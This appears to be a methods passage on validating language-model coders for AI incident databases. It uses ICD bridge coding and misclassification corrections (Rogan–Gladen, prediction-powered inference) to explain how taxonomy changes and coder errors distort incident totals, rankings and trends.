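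These advantages depend on someone checking the model against human codes that were not used to write the prompt. That check is unfinished for MIT's tracker. One of its pages says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article is forthcoming. Its home page says that "a systematic validation study has not yet been completed". The two statements are compatible because the first result comes from a pilot and the larger study is still to come.

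### A protocol for validating a model coder

The team should start with two separate samples of incidents, a development set and a test set. At least two people should code both sets independently, without seeing the model's answers. The team can use the development set as often as it likes to write prompts and compare models, but it should not use the test set until it has settled on a model, a prompt and the scores it will accept. If anyone revises the prompt after looking at errors in the test set, that set becomes development data and the team needs a new test set.

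New incidents are good test material because they and their published labels are less likely to be in a model's training data. At its recent rate of growth, the AI Incident Database would add enough incidents for a test set of 100 in about two months. A set that size would average only about four incidents per MIT subdomain, so the team will have to add rare cases and reweight the results, as it would when testing human coders.

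The disputed incidents should stay in the test set. *Jawboning the Fed* points out that scoring a model only on items where people agree selects the easier cases and raises its measured accuracy. A team can report a separate score for the clear cases. That score would also expose a failure like the 44.9%.

For each category, the team should publish how many incidents the model missed, how many it wrongly included, and its total next to each person's. These figures would make an undercount like the one for societal impact assessment obvious. The team should also report how closely the model agrees with each person and how closely the people agree with each other on the same incidents. Legal categories and severity need separate scores.

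For every stored code, the team should record the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings, the reports supplied and the date. Mengesha and colleagues log the exact model name for each run. The early version of MIT's tool used "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so a new release could have changed the coder without the team choosing to change it. After any change of model or prompt, the team should repeat the test and recode the whole archive, because a trend that spans two coders may show only the difference between them. The team should also log incidents that failed to process. Popchanovska and colleagues lost nine records because the model returned its answers in the wrong format, and could report the loss only because they had counted the records at every stage.

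Finally, people should review the model's codes for rare categories, the most severe harms, and incidents that repeated runs or different models code differently. They should also check a random sample of the remaining incidents for cases the model missed.

Any record that could dominate a total needs the same attention. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, their program found 12 matching records for 2025 and estimated that these contained between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. On inspection, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composite stories based on sources such as a company's statement about its users. Nearly the whole estimate depended on how the model had interpreted the six tests and composite stories, which a person could read in an afternoon.

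## Keeping trends comparable when categories change

When a taxonomy changes, a chart that spans the change can show a rise or fall that never happened. Health statisticians have long dealt with this problem, because the United States has used ten versions of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) since 1900. Their best tool is bridge coding, which means classifying the same records under both the old and new versions. Any difference between the two totals then comes from the coding.

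### One year of deaths coded twice

The United States moved from the ninth revision (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10) for deaths in 1999. The number of categories rose from about 5,000 to about 8,000, and some of the coding rules changed too. To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. They covered 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%. For each cause of death, they then calculated

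comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9.

For septicemia, a severe infection of the bloodstream, the ratio is 21,258 / 17,791 = 1.19. For viral hepatitis, it is 1,123 / 1,346 = 0.83. The new version therefore raised the septicemia count by 19% and lowered the viral hepatitis count by 17% for the same death certificates.

| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
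|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | ICD-10 includes "Alzheimer's-type dementia", which ICD-9 placed under presenile dementia |
| Septicemia | 1.19 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia when a certificate lists both |
| Cancer | 1.01 | Gains and losses almost cancel out |
| Viral hepatitis | 0.83 | Coders now choose HIV when a certificate lists both |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | Coders now treat pneumonia as a consequence of many other conditions |

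These ratios were preliminary, but the final ones are similar. *Comparability ratio*, a reference page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease.

The new version also changed the ranking of the sixth through tenth leading causes of death but left the top five in the same order.

| Rank in 1996 | Under ICD-9 | Under ICD-10 |
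|---|---|---|
| 6 | Influenza and pneumonia | Diabetes |
| 7 | Diabetes | Influenza and pneumonia |
| 8 | HIV | Alzheimer's disease |
| 9 | Suicide | HIV |
| 10 | Chronic liver disease | Suicide |

Both columns describe the same year, so Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten without any additional deaths. According to a study cited by Kusnoor and colleagues, the move to ICD-10 also changed Puerto Rico's leading cause of death from heart disease to cancer.

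To compare years on either side of a revision, an analyst multiplies the old count by the ratio. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, a drop of 31%. The adjusted figure for 1998 is

91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144,

so the real drop was only 0.7%. Without the adjustment, a health department might have credited its vaccination campaign with saving 28,000 lives.

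### The rule behind the fall in pneumonia deaths

Pneumonia has a category in both versions, and a crosswalk based on definitions could reasonably have rated the two categories equal. The deaths moved because the rule for choosing between categories changed. A death certificate often lists several conditions, but the main statistics count only the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. Under Rule 3, coders must replace the condition they provisionally selected if it is obviously a direct consequence of another condition on the certificate.

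ICD-10 applies this rule to pneumonia much more widely than ICD-9 did. If a certificate lists pneumonia as the cause of death and stroke as a contributing condition, coders are now more likely to count the death as a stroke death. Anderson and colleagues found that most of the deaths added to the stroke category had been pneumonia deaths under ICD-9. Other former pneumonia deaths moved to heart disease, cancer, chronic lung disease and several other categories.

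If an AI incident database changed its rule for choosing the primary category from "the most severe harm" to "the earliest failure in the chain", its category totals could change as much as the pneumonia count did, even if the category definitions stayed the same.

Default assumptions can have a similar effect. Under ICD-9, coders assumed that a vehicle accident on a road involved a motor vehicle. ICD-10 requires the death certificate to specify a motor vehicle, which lowered the count of motor vehicle deaths by 15%. US officials then decided to keep the old assumption for accidents on roads, which raised the ratio of deaths counted under ICD-10 to those counted under ICD-9 from 0.85 to 0.98.

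### Where comparability ratios break down

A ratio measures only the net effect of a revision. The ratio for cancer is only 1.01, but many deaths moved into the category from pneumonia while others moved out to HIV or to tumors of uncertain behavior. An analyst studying who dies of cancer would therefore have a somewhat different group of people after 1999. The categories within a group can also change much more than the group's total. The ratio is 1.05 for chronic lower respiratory diseases as a group, but 0.39 for bronchitis, which is one of them. A team should publish the ratios with a table showing how many records moved from each old category to each new one.

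Ratios can also go out of date. Nearly all the deaths that ICD-9 placed under presenile dementia count as Alzheimer's disease under ICD-10. The ratio for any year is therefore roughly the sum of the two ICD-9 counts divided by the count for Alzheimer's alone:

| Year | Alzheimer's disease | Presenile dementia | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 21,397 | 11,877 | 1.56 |
| 1997 | 22,475 | 13,622 | 1.61 |
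| 1998 | 22,725 | 15,672 | 1.69 |

The ratio rose because presenile dementia was growing faster. Applying the 1996 ratio of 1.55 to the 1998 count would give about 35,300 deaths instead of 38,400. The chart would then show a 9% increase in 1999 even if the true number had not changed.

One ratio may not suit every part of the population either. CDC warns against applying its ratios to separate age groups, races or sexes, because causes of death differ between these groups. In *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis*, Rey, Aouba and colleagues (2011) tested 47 sudden jumps in European death rates, most of which resulted from coding changes, and found that the size of the jump differed significantly by age in 23 of them.

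Ratios from one country are also a poor guide to another. For strokes and related diseases, Rey and colleagues list ratios of 0.97 in France, 1.03 in Sweden and 1.13 in England and Wales for the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10. A French analyst who used the ratio for England and Wales would have adjusted in the wrong direction. Rey and colleagues attribute such differences to the mix of diseases within each category, how doctors fill in certificates, and how each country interprets the coding rules.

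A ratio can include mistakes in the recoding. Software did most of the recoding in the US study, and errors in its decision tables caused part of the fall in deaths assigned to viral hepatitis. The software also rejected about a fifth of the certificates, many of them for rare or complicated deaths. Staff had time to code only 13,703 of the rejected certificates by hand, so the study was weakest on the deaths that were hardest to classify.

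Even a sample of nearly two million can miss rare categories. Barbieri, Meslé and colleagues (2026), in *Cause-of-death data series to monitor cause-specific mortality across time and space*, report that 45% of all possible ICD-9 codes and 56% of ICD-10 codes do not appear in the 1996 data. To fill such gaps, they look for the smallest groups of categories that cover the same medical conditions in both versions. Some groups contain one category from each version. The hepatitis group needs several from each because ICD-9 and ICD-10 divide the viral, alcoholic and chronic forms differently. Each group's total should then continue smoothly across the revision, and they estimate how to divide it among the newer categories. They have reconstructed trends for 18 countries this way, but had to work out the divisions separately for each.

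### Estimating the jump from the trend

Bridge coding is expensive, and many countries have never done it. The alternative is to look at the published totals for each year and estimate how far each cause jumped when the version changed. van der Stegen, Koren and colleagues (2014), in *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes*, did this for Italy, Canada and the Netherlands. They modeled each cause's share of all deaths as

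share = smooth trend + yearly fluctuation + jump × version,

where the version is 0 in the ICD-9 years and 1 in the ICD-10 years. They also required the jumps for all causes to add up to zero, because a new classification can move deaths between categories but can't create any. Without this condition, the model would have added 1,153 deaths to Italy's total.

Of 17 broad groups of causes, 13 had a statistically significant jump in Italy, 7 in Canada and 3 in the Netherlands. A jump is easier to detect in a large category with little fluctuation from year to year, so these counts don't show which country's data the revision disrupted most.

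Italy and Canada had also done bridge coding, so van der Stegen and colleagues could compare it with the time-series method. The estimated changes were usually in the same direction, but those from the time-series method tended to be larger. For respiratory diseases in Italy, one method showed an increase and the other a decrease. The Italian series covered only five years after the change to ICD-10, two of which were missing, and Italy had introduced a different automatic coding method at the same time.

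The main weakness of the time-series method is that it assumes real trends are smooth. If a new treatment sharply reduced deaths from a disease in the year of the revision, the model would count the fall as a coding effect and remove it. The method also can't show where the deaths in a shrinking category went. Automatic detection can also miss real coding changes. Rey and colleagues' program found no jump for Hodgkin's disease in Sweden, although bridge coding had given a ratio of 1.13.

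The method is still useful for finding changes that nobody announced. Rey and colleagues' program detected several jumps in East Germany in 1990 and 1991, when no new version of the ICD came into use. In 1991, recorded deaths from ischemic heart disease rose by 43% and those from hypertension fell by 49%. The statistical office explained that the entire coding staff had changed. Replacing the language model that codes incidents in an AI incident database is a comparable change, and the people who maintain the database should expect similar jumps.

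A detected jump in AI incident data is better used as a warning of a possible coding change than as a basis for correcting the trend. Most archives have only a few years of consistent data, and real incidents can increase abruptly when a company releases a popular product. A model that assumes smooth trends would often misclassify such an increase as a coding change.

### Hospital codes in 2015 and the move to ICD-11

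US hospitals kept using a version of ICD-9 for billing until October 2015. Kusnoor and colleagues describe a study of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, that found sudden changes in how often conditions were diagnosed after the switch. The changes ranged from a fall of 8.9% for cardiac arrhythmias to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses. But among a million patients in the veterans' health system, diagnoses of 34 chronic conditions were mostly consistent across the switch, with exceptions such as Alzheimer's disease and HIV.

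Changing the default for missing information can create a false trend, as happened in injury data when hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM. Under the new guidelines, coders had to record an injury as accidental if they didn't know the intent. Slavova, Costich and colleagues (2018), in *Interrupted time series design*, fitted separate trend lines to Kentucky's hospital records before and after the switch. They found that the share of injuries coded as unintentional jumped by 3.3 percentage points, while the share of undetermined intent fell by 3.4 points. Sebastião, Metzger and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition*, found the same pattern among young adults in 12 states, along with a drop in recorded assaults. An AI codebook that replaced "unclear" with "accidental" would produce the same false trend.

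Slavova and colleagues also found that injuries from overexertion seemed to fall sharply for a year and then recover. The first edition of the new codes had no code for overexertion, and one was added in October 2016. The chart showed a low number instead of a gap because the category also covered a few slips and stumbles, which did have a code.

Scores that combine several codes can change too. Nikiema, Thiam and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision*, converted the records of US hospital patients to ICD-11 and recalculated a standard measure of how many serious conditions each patient had. The average rose from 1.78 to 1.92, although the patients were the same. The researchers converted the codes with mapping tables and did not reread the medical records, so some of the difference may come from the tables. A severity index that combines several harm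 ratings could shift in the same way, so database maintainers should recalculate it for old incidents whenever one of the ratings changes.

The next large revision is ICD-11, which the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2019 and has recommended since 2022. Countries are moving to it at very different speeds. *ICD-11 and diabetes* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72 countries had begun implementation by May 2024. Brazil aims to finish in 2027, Japan plans to start using ICD-11 for deaths that year, and Korea and Australia have target dates in 2031. *A case for the introduction of the ICD-11 in Germany* reports that Malaysia completed its transition in 2025.

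However, Barbieri and colleagues write that no country has implemented ICD-11 and that all countries still code deaths under ICD-10. Some of this disagreement may come from counting different records, because a country can introduce the new codes in hospitals before it publishes deaths under them. WHO was still teaching the basics of ICD-11 in September 2026. Malaysia's health ministry described its experience in WHO's technical briefing *Using the ICD-11 API* (2026), and Rwanda's identification agency presented its work on death reporting in WHO's *From Medical Certification of Cause of Death to Statistics* (2026).

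Many countries will need to code records under both versions for a time, and an early Korean trial suggests that this will be difficult. Zhou and colleagues report that coders in the trial agreed on only 34% of the ICD-11 codes for 172 cases, and that agreement was 23% for diagnoses that require a combination of codes. Ratios from such data would partly reflect which coder handled which record. Coders therefore need to apply the new version consistently before anyone uses it for bridge coding.

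### Version changes in AI taxonomies

AI taxonomies have already changed in several ways. For example, the MIT domain taxonomy gained a subdomain for multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact. If coders must choose one subdomain per incident, most of the incidents they assign to the new subdomain would otherwise have gone to older ones.

COVID-19 brought health statisticians a new selection rule as well as new codes, according to *COVID-19 as cause of death*, a Dutch bridge coding study. WHO told coders not to attribute a COVID-19 death to another disease, such as cancer, that might have made the infection worse. MIT's coders would need an equally clear rule for an incident in which two agents interact and one of them has a security flaw. Otherwise, the size of the new category would depend on each coder's preference.

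In this invented example, a team codes the same 1,000 incidents from 2025 before and after adding the multi-agent subdomain.

| Subdomain | Old version | New version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 200 | 170 | 0.85 |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 80 | 70 | 0.88 |
| Multi-agent risks | No category | 40 | Undefined |
| All others | 720 | 720 | 1.00 |

In 2026, the team uses only the new version and finds 190 robustness failures. The adjusted count for 2025 is 200 × 0.85 = 170, so robustness failures rose by 12%. Comparing 190 with the unadjusted count of 200 would wrongly show a 5% fall. The multi-agent subdomain has no old count to divide by, so it has no ratio, and adjusting old totals can't produce a history for it.

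The ratio of 0.85 also depends on how common multi-agent systems were in 2025. Suppose such systems were rare in 2022, and only two of the archive's 100 robustness failures from that year involved several agents. The correct count under the new version is 98, but the ratio gives 85. The team would report that robustness failures doubled between 2022 and 2025, from 85 to 170, when the true increase was 73%. This is the same problem as the changing ratio for Alzheimer's disease, but AI systems can change much faster than causes of death.

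Broader categories reduce the problem. In the invented example, robustness and multi-agent risks belong to the same domain, so that domain gains only the 10 incidents that came from security. A team with no time to recode could show the domain as a continuous trend and start the line for multi-agent risks in 2025.

The two versions of CSET's taxonomy are harder to connect. The first records only the primary economic sector for each incident, while the second allows several sectors but doesn't identify the primary one. A sector that is often involved but seldom primary would therefore seem to grow after the switch. Converting codes in either direction requires going back to the reports.

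Intangible harms are easier to compare in one respect, because the second version merged harms that had occurred with harms that might occur, and an analyst can merge the older data in the same way. But the second version has no category for psychological harm, so a chart should leave a gap there for that version's data. Showing zero cases would repeat the mistake made with overexertion injuries in Kentucky.

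A law can also change an incident's category when the taxonomy's wording stays the same. An amendment to the EU's AI Act made "nudification" apps, which use AI to create nude images of real people, a prohibited practice starting December 2, 2026. If a person used the same app in the same way on December 1 and December 3, the two incidents would fall into different legal categories.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a database records 50 incidents in November and 50 in December. Two incidents in each month involve practices that were already prohibited. Five incidents in November and three in December involve nudification apps.

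| Coding rule | Prohibited in November | Prohibited in December |
|---|---|---|
| Law on the date of the incident | 2 | 5 |
| Law as of December 2, 2026, for all incidents | 7 | 5 |

Under the first rule, the number of prohibited practices more than doubles, while under the second it falls by almost a third. Both results are correct. A regulator estimating its caseload needs the first, and a researcher studying whether these acts are becoming less common needs the second. The database should store both codes, the date of the incident and the version of the law. If a language model does the coding, the prompt should specify which version to apply, since a model given only the current text will treat the November incidents as violations.

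The time-series method would be particularly misleading here. The ban may discourage people from using the apps, and any such effect would begin at about the same time as the change in coding, so the method couldn't separate the two.

### Adjusting old totals or recoding the archive

Death registries adjust old totals because they can rarely recode every record. At the 1996 rate, the twenty years of US deaths coded under ICD-9 would amount to about 46 million certificates. AI incident databases are much smaller. MIT's tracker covers 1,600 incidents, and a language model can reread all of them whenever the taxonomy changes. The OECD's monitor has more than 18,000 entries, but in the US study, even more deaths than that moved into or out of some single causes.

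Recoding is therefore the better choice for most AI databases. Each incident is coded individually under the new categories, so the team can calculate trends for any country, sector or period without assuming that one ratio fits them all. Recoding also lets the team add older cases to a new category, which a ratio cannot do.

| | Apply a ratio | Recode the archive |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A sample coded under both versions | The original reports for every incident |
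| What it produces | Adjusted totals | A new code for each incident |
| New categories | No history | History as far back as the reports allow |
| Subgroups and distant years | Unreliable without separate ratios | Available directly |
| Main risk | The mix of incidents changes | The coder makes consistent errors |

Recoding is limited by what the old reports contain. Reports from 2019 may not mention whether several AI systems interacted, because nobody thought it important at the time. Hospitals face the same problem with ICD-11. Zhou and colleagues describe a pilot in West China in which medical records often lacked the detail that the new codes required. If an old report lacks the necessary facts, the correct code is "unclear", and the team should show how many incidents have that code each year. Otherwise, a category may seem to grow only because reporters began to describe it.

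Reports can also accumulate after an incident. If a team recodes a 2023 incident using a court judgment from 2026, it changes the evidence as well as the taxonomy. The new code may be more accurate, but the later evidence will make older incidents look better documented than recent ones. To measure the effect of the new categories alone, the team should first recode each incident from the reports that the original coder had.

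A change of coder needs a separate check. Suppose a team replaces its language model and its taxonomy in the same month. The old model with the old taxonomy put 200 incidents in a category, and the new model with the new taxonomy puts 187 there, an apparent fall of 6.5%. The team then runs the new model with the old taxonomy and gets 220. The change of model raised the count by 10%, and the change of taxonomy lowered it by 15%. In this invented example the two effects partly cancel out, so a small overall difference does not prove that two coding systems are equivalent. The additional run costs little, and Italy's statisticians would have needed something like it to separate the effects of ICD-10 from those of their new coding method.

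A ratio is still the only option if the original reports are unavailable. A regulator may publish totals but keep the reports confidential, or an archive may have lost the articles behind its older entries. A ratio is also reasonable for a database that relies on human coders, as CSET's did, because coding a sample twice is much more practical than recoding the whole database.

The sample has to include incidents from every old category, because a sample of only robustness failures would show which incidents leave that category but not which ones enter it. The sample also has to be fairly large. If 15 of 100 randomly selected robustness failures move to another category and none move in, the ratio is 0.85, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.91. For 200 incidents, the adjusted count could then be anywhere from 154 to 182. A team should not use a ratio from another database, for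 the same reason that France can't use England's ratios.

Whichever method it uses, the team should mark the date of the change on every chart and keep the old codes next to the new ones. It should also make category changes together, since each separate change creates another break to measure. The team should keep the double-coded records as well. US statisticians have done bridge coding for every revision since the move from the fourth to the fifth, but Barbieri and colleagues report that only the data from the 1996 study are still accessible.

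## Turning coded incidents into totals, rankings and trends

In December 2025, a system called Autoland landed a plane in Colorado after an emergency. The OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) shows that the monitor's language model classified the landing as an AI incident because the system's use "directly led to harm avoidance". The OECD defines an incident as an event in which AI leads to harm, so this entry is a false positive. One false positive barely affects a total of nearly 20,000, but if a coder regularly makes the same kind of mistake, the totals will be wrong, and any ranking or trend based on them may be wrong too.

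### How coding errors change a count

Two rates describe a coder's errors in a category. Sensitivity is the share of the category's true incidents that the coder finds. Specificity is the share of all other incidents that the coder correctly leaves out. Together they determine the share of incidents that the coder assigns to the category:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

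Suppose that 100 of an archive's 1,000 incidents truly concern privacy, and that the coder has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The coder finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly includes 45 of the other 900, so the observed share is

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%.

The next year, the true share doubles to 20%. The coder now finds 160 of the 200 privacy incidents and wrongly includes 40 of the other 800. These errors cancel out, so the observed share is also 20%. The trend is still wrong, because the observed share rose by only 60% while the true share rose by 100%.

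Suppose the true share stays at 10%, but the team switches to a coder with a specificity of 0.90. The observed share becomes 0.08 + 0.09 = 17%. The change of coder alone makes privacy incidents appear to have risen by 36%.

The table shows how the first coder's errors affect categories of different sizes.

| True share | Observed share | Share of the coder's "yes" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
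| 1% | 5.75% | 86% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% | 9% |

If the error rates stay the same, the observed share moves in the same direction as the true share, but the observed change is the true change multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here. A team that keeps the same coder will therefore understate changes in a category's share but won't report changes that didn't happen.

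Counts don't have this protection. Suppose there are 100 privacy incidents in each of two years, but the archive grows from 1,000 incidents to 2,000. A coder correctly identifies 80 of the privacy incidents each year, but also wrongly includes 45 other incidents in the first year and 95 in the second, so the count rises from 125 to 175. A chart would show a 40% increase in privacy incidents, although the true number did not change. AI incident archives are growing quickly, so this error probably affects many of their small categories.

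Rankings can be wrong when a coder's error rates differ between categories. Suppose 10% of incidents truly belong to category A and 8% to category B. If the coder has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 for A, the observed share of A is 8.9%. If the coder has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for B, the observed share of B is 11.8%, so B ranks above A.

### Correcting the share

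Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction that reverses the formula above:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first coder, this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10%. For the second, it gives (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 10%, so the false increase disappears. But the correction requires each coder's own error rates. If the team applied the first coder's rates to the second coder's labels, the corrected share would be (0.17 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 16%, and the false increase would grow from 36% to 60%.

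To find those rates, the team needs a reference standard, which is a fairly large set of incidents whose correct categories it knows. Suppose the team estimates specificity from 100 incidents outside the category, and the coder wrongly included five of them. The 95% interval for the rate of false inclusion runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. An observed share of 12.5% could then correspond to a true share from about 2% to 14%, even if the team knew the sensitivity exactly. The correction can also produce impossible results, such as a true share of −1.3% from an observed share of 4% and a specificity of 0.95. A negative share usually means that the specificity estimate doesn't fit these incidents.

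The error rates must also hold for the data the team corrects. A model that codes American news reports well may wrongly include more incidents when it reads translated reports. Its errors can also change over time. If companies release a new kind of product whose failures resemble privacy leaks, specificity may fall even though the model and the prompt stay the same.

The correction depends on whose coding is treated as right. Suppose one panel of experts puts 100 of 1,000 incidents in a category and an equally qualified panel puts 150 there. The corrected share is 10% if the team measures the coder's errors against the first panel and 15% if it uses the second. The method estimates how the reference panel would have coded the archive, but it can't show which panel is right. The MIT pilot's reviewers agreed poorly on severity, so a corrected total for severity would look more precise than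 the evidence allows. The team should publish a separate estimate for each panel or reviewer and treat the gap between the estimates as part of the uncertainty.

### Several categories and a small human sample

When coders choose among several exclusive categories, an incident missed in one category is counted in another. The correction then needs a confusion matrix, which shows how the coder classified the incidents that truly belong to each category. Here is an invented example.

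| Coder's choice | Truly privacy | Truly security | Truly other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Security | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Other | 5% | 10% | 90% |

If the true shares are 20% privacy, 10% security and 70% other, the observed share for security is

0.20 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 14.5%.

The observed share for security is 45% larger than its true share, while the observed share for privacy, 20.5%, is almost right. Each category has one such equation, and software can solve them together to recover the true shares. The percentages in the matrix are harder to find. MIT's 24 subdomains can be confused with one another in 24 × 23 = 552 ways, and no existing sample of human codes is large enough to estimate how often each occurs. Estimating the percentages for the seven domains would be much easier.

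A newer approach avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. A model codes the whole archive, people code a random sample of it, and the team uses the difference between them in the sample to adjust the model's total:

corrected share = model's share in the archive + (people's share − model's share) in the sample.

Suppose a model puts 12.5% of 10,000 incidents in a category. In a random sample of 500, people put 52 incidents there (10.4%) and the model puts 64 (12.8%). The corrected share is 12.5% + 10.4% − 12.8% = 10.1%. In *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a general version of this correction that also works for averages and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals remain valid even if the model is poor.

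A poor model does make the method less useful, though. If the people and the model disagree about 34 of the 500 incidents, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the human sample alone. Coding 10,000 incidents with the model therefore narrows the margin about as much as having people code another 190. If they disagree about only 10 incidents, the margin falls to about 1.2 points.

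The team needs a new human sample for each period it wants to compare. With two samples like the first, the margin for the change between periods is about 3.3 points, so the team couldn't distinguish a rise from 10% to 12% from no change. This method also treats people's answers as correct, so it has the same problem as the Rogan–Gladen correction when people disagree.

### The rise in US maternal deaths

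These errors can distort important statistics, such as the recorded rate of maternal deaths in the United States. Kusnoor and colleagues describe a 13% rise in maternal deaths from 1998 to 1999, when the country moved to ICD-10. Part of the rise came from coders classifying more "indirect" deaths as maternal, meaning deaths from conditions such as heart disease that pregnancy made worse. After researchers applied the comparability ratio, the increase was no longer statistically significant.

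A larger change followed in 2003, when a new standard death certificate added a checkbox for whether a woman was pregnant when she died or had been pregnant in the past year. Officials added it because certificates often failed to mention pregnancy, so the statistics missed many maternal deaths. States adopted the checkbox at different times over more than a decade, which made its effect look like a steady national trend.

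The checkbox raised sensitivity but also lowered specificity, because some people filling in certificates ticked it by mistake. Even a small error rate matters, since most women who die in their reproductive years don't die from maternal causes. Suppose that 70,000 such women die each year, 1,000 of them from maternal causes. The old certificates identify 600 of these maternal deaths and include no false ones. The new certificates identify 950 but also wrongly include 0.5% of the other 69,000 deaths, or 345. The recorded number rises from 600 to 1,295, although the same number of women die. About half of this increase comes from better detection and half from error.

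Researchers still dispute how much of the reported increase in US maternal mortality was real. In *Maternal mortality in the United States* (2024), Joseph and colleagues report that the official rate rose from 9.65 deaths per 100,000 live births in 1999–2002 to 23.6 in 2018–2021. When they counted only deaths whose certificates mentioned pregnancy among the causes, the rate barely changed, from 10.2 to 10.4. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention objected that this method misses many maternal deaths.

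Both sides can be partly right. Joseph and colleagues' method removes most of the false ticks but again misses deaths when the certificate doesn't mention pregnancy, so its rates are probably too low. It is better evidence about the trend, as long as doctors were about equally likely to mention pregnancy in both periods. If the checkbox made them less careful to write it down, the method could hide a real increase. The evidence suggests most of the recorded rise came from changes in measurement, but it doesn't establish the true rate in either period.

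AI incident databases could easily repeat this history. If a reporting form adds a question such as "Did the system treat groups unequally?", reporters will include cases they used to leave out, but some will also answer yes by mistake. Both will raise the count, and researchers can only tell how much of the rise is error by checking individual reports.

### Mentions of a risk are not occurrences

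Even perfectly coded data may not measure what a reader wants to know. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks mentioned in documents, so its percentages describe what those documents discuss. Slattery and colleagues report two percentages for each subdomain. The table gives three examples from the April 2025 version, which has 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
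|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% |

Toxic content ranks above discrimination by number of entries, but only about half as many documents mention it. Entries for multi-agent risks are even more concentrated, with roughly 50 coming from about three documents. If a framework divides one topic into 20 risks, that topic gains 20 entries. The share of documents that mention a risk is therefore the better measure of how widely people discuss it.

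Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 5% of the repository's entries. In the AI Incident Database's May–July 2026 batch, Atherton grouped 27 of 148 new incidents (18%) under scams, impersonation and fraud. The definitions differ somewhat, but the percentages wouldn't be comparable even with identical definitions, because the first counts risks that authors chose to list and the second counts reported events. Neither percentage measures likelihood. Authors may include a risk because it would be catastrophic, because earlier lists included it or because it is new, so a company shouldn't divide its safety budget according to the repository's percentages.

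### Why the databases' totals differ

An incident database's total depends heavily on how it collects incidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It gives 435 incidents in the OECD's monitor for January 2026, and a six-month average of 326 a month. That average is about 11 times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025.

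The OECD monitor's combined total of incidents and hazards is growing even faster. It rose from about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 19,660 on December 5. That gain of about 2,000 in 12 weeks is larger than the 1,618 incident numbers that the AI Incident Database had issued by the end of July, nearly six years after its launch.

Much of the gap comes from how events enter each collection. Human editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI considers the resulting records higher in quality, but notes that editors add them more slowly and that coverage favors English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's automated system processes news in many languages.

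The databases also divide events differently. The AI Incident Database's editors add later coverage to the existing incident. The OECD's system adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the system is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. This inflates the count for stories that stay in the news, such as long lawsuits. One entry from December 2, 2026, concerns Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, a dispute that was by then more than a year old.

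Counting hazards adds many entries in which no harm has happened yet. Of the nine entries the OECD listed for December 2, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings by officials, agencies or public figures. Elon Musk's warning about human extinction was one of the five, and its harm type was "Physical (death)".

People can also confuse incidents with reports. Slattery and colleagues wrote in a preprint that the AI Incident Database contains over 3,000 "real-world instances" of harm or near harm. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports about them, so the preprint's figure almost certainly refers to reports.

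Incident counts don't measure the size of events either. In Atherton's list, Discord's reported banning of more than 8,000 users by mistake is one incident (1585), while the crashes of two delivery robots into bus shelters in Chicago are two (1567 and 1568).

These differences affect any study that combines databases. Of the 1,331 child-related incidents that Jiao and colleagues collected, 1,143 (86%) came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The results therefore mostly reflect the monitor's selection of news and its rules for separating events. Jiao and colleagues caution that "prevalence" in their paper means frequency in public reports. They coded 316 incidents as sexualization and 79 as addiction or compulsive use, but they don't conclude that sexualization is four times as common. Dependence on a chatbot develops privately over months and rarely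 produces an event that a journalist can report.

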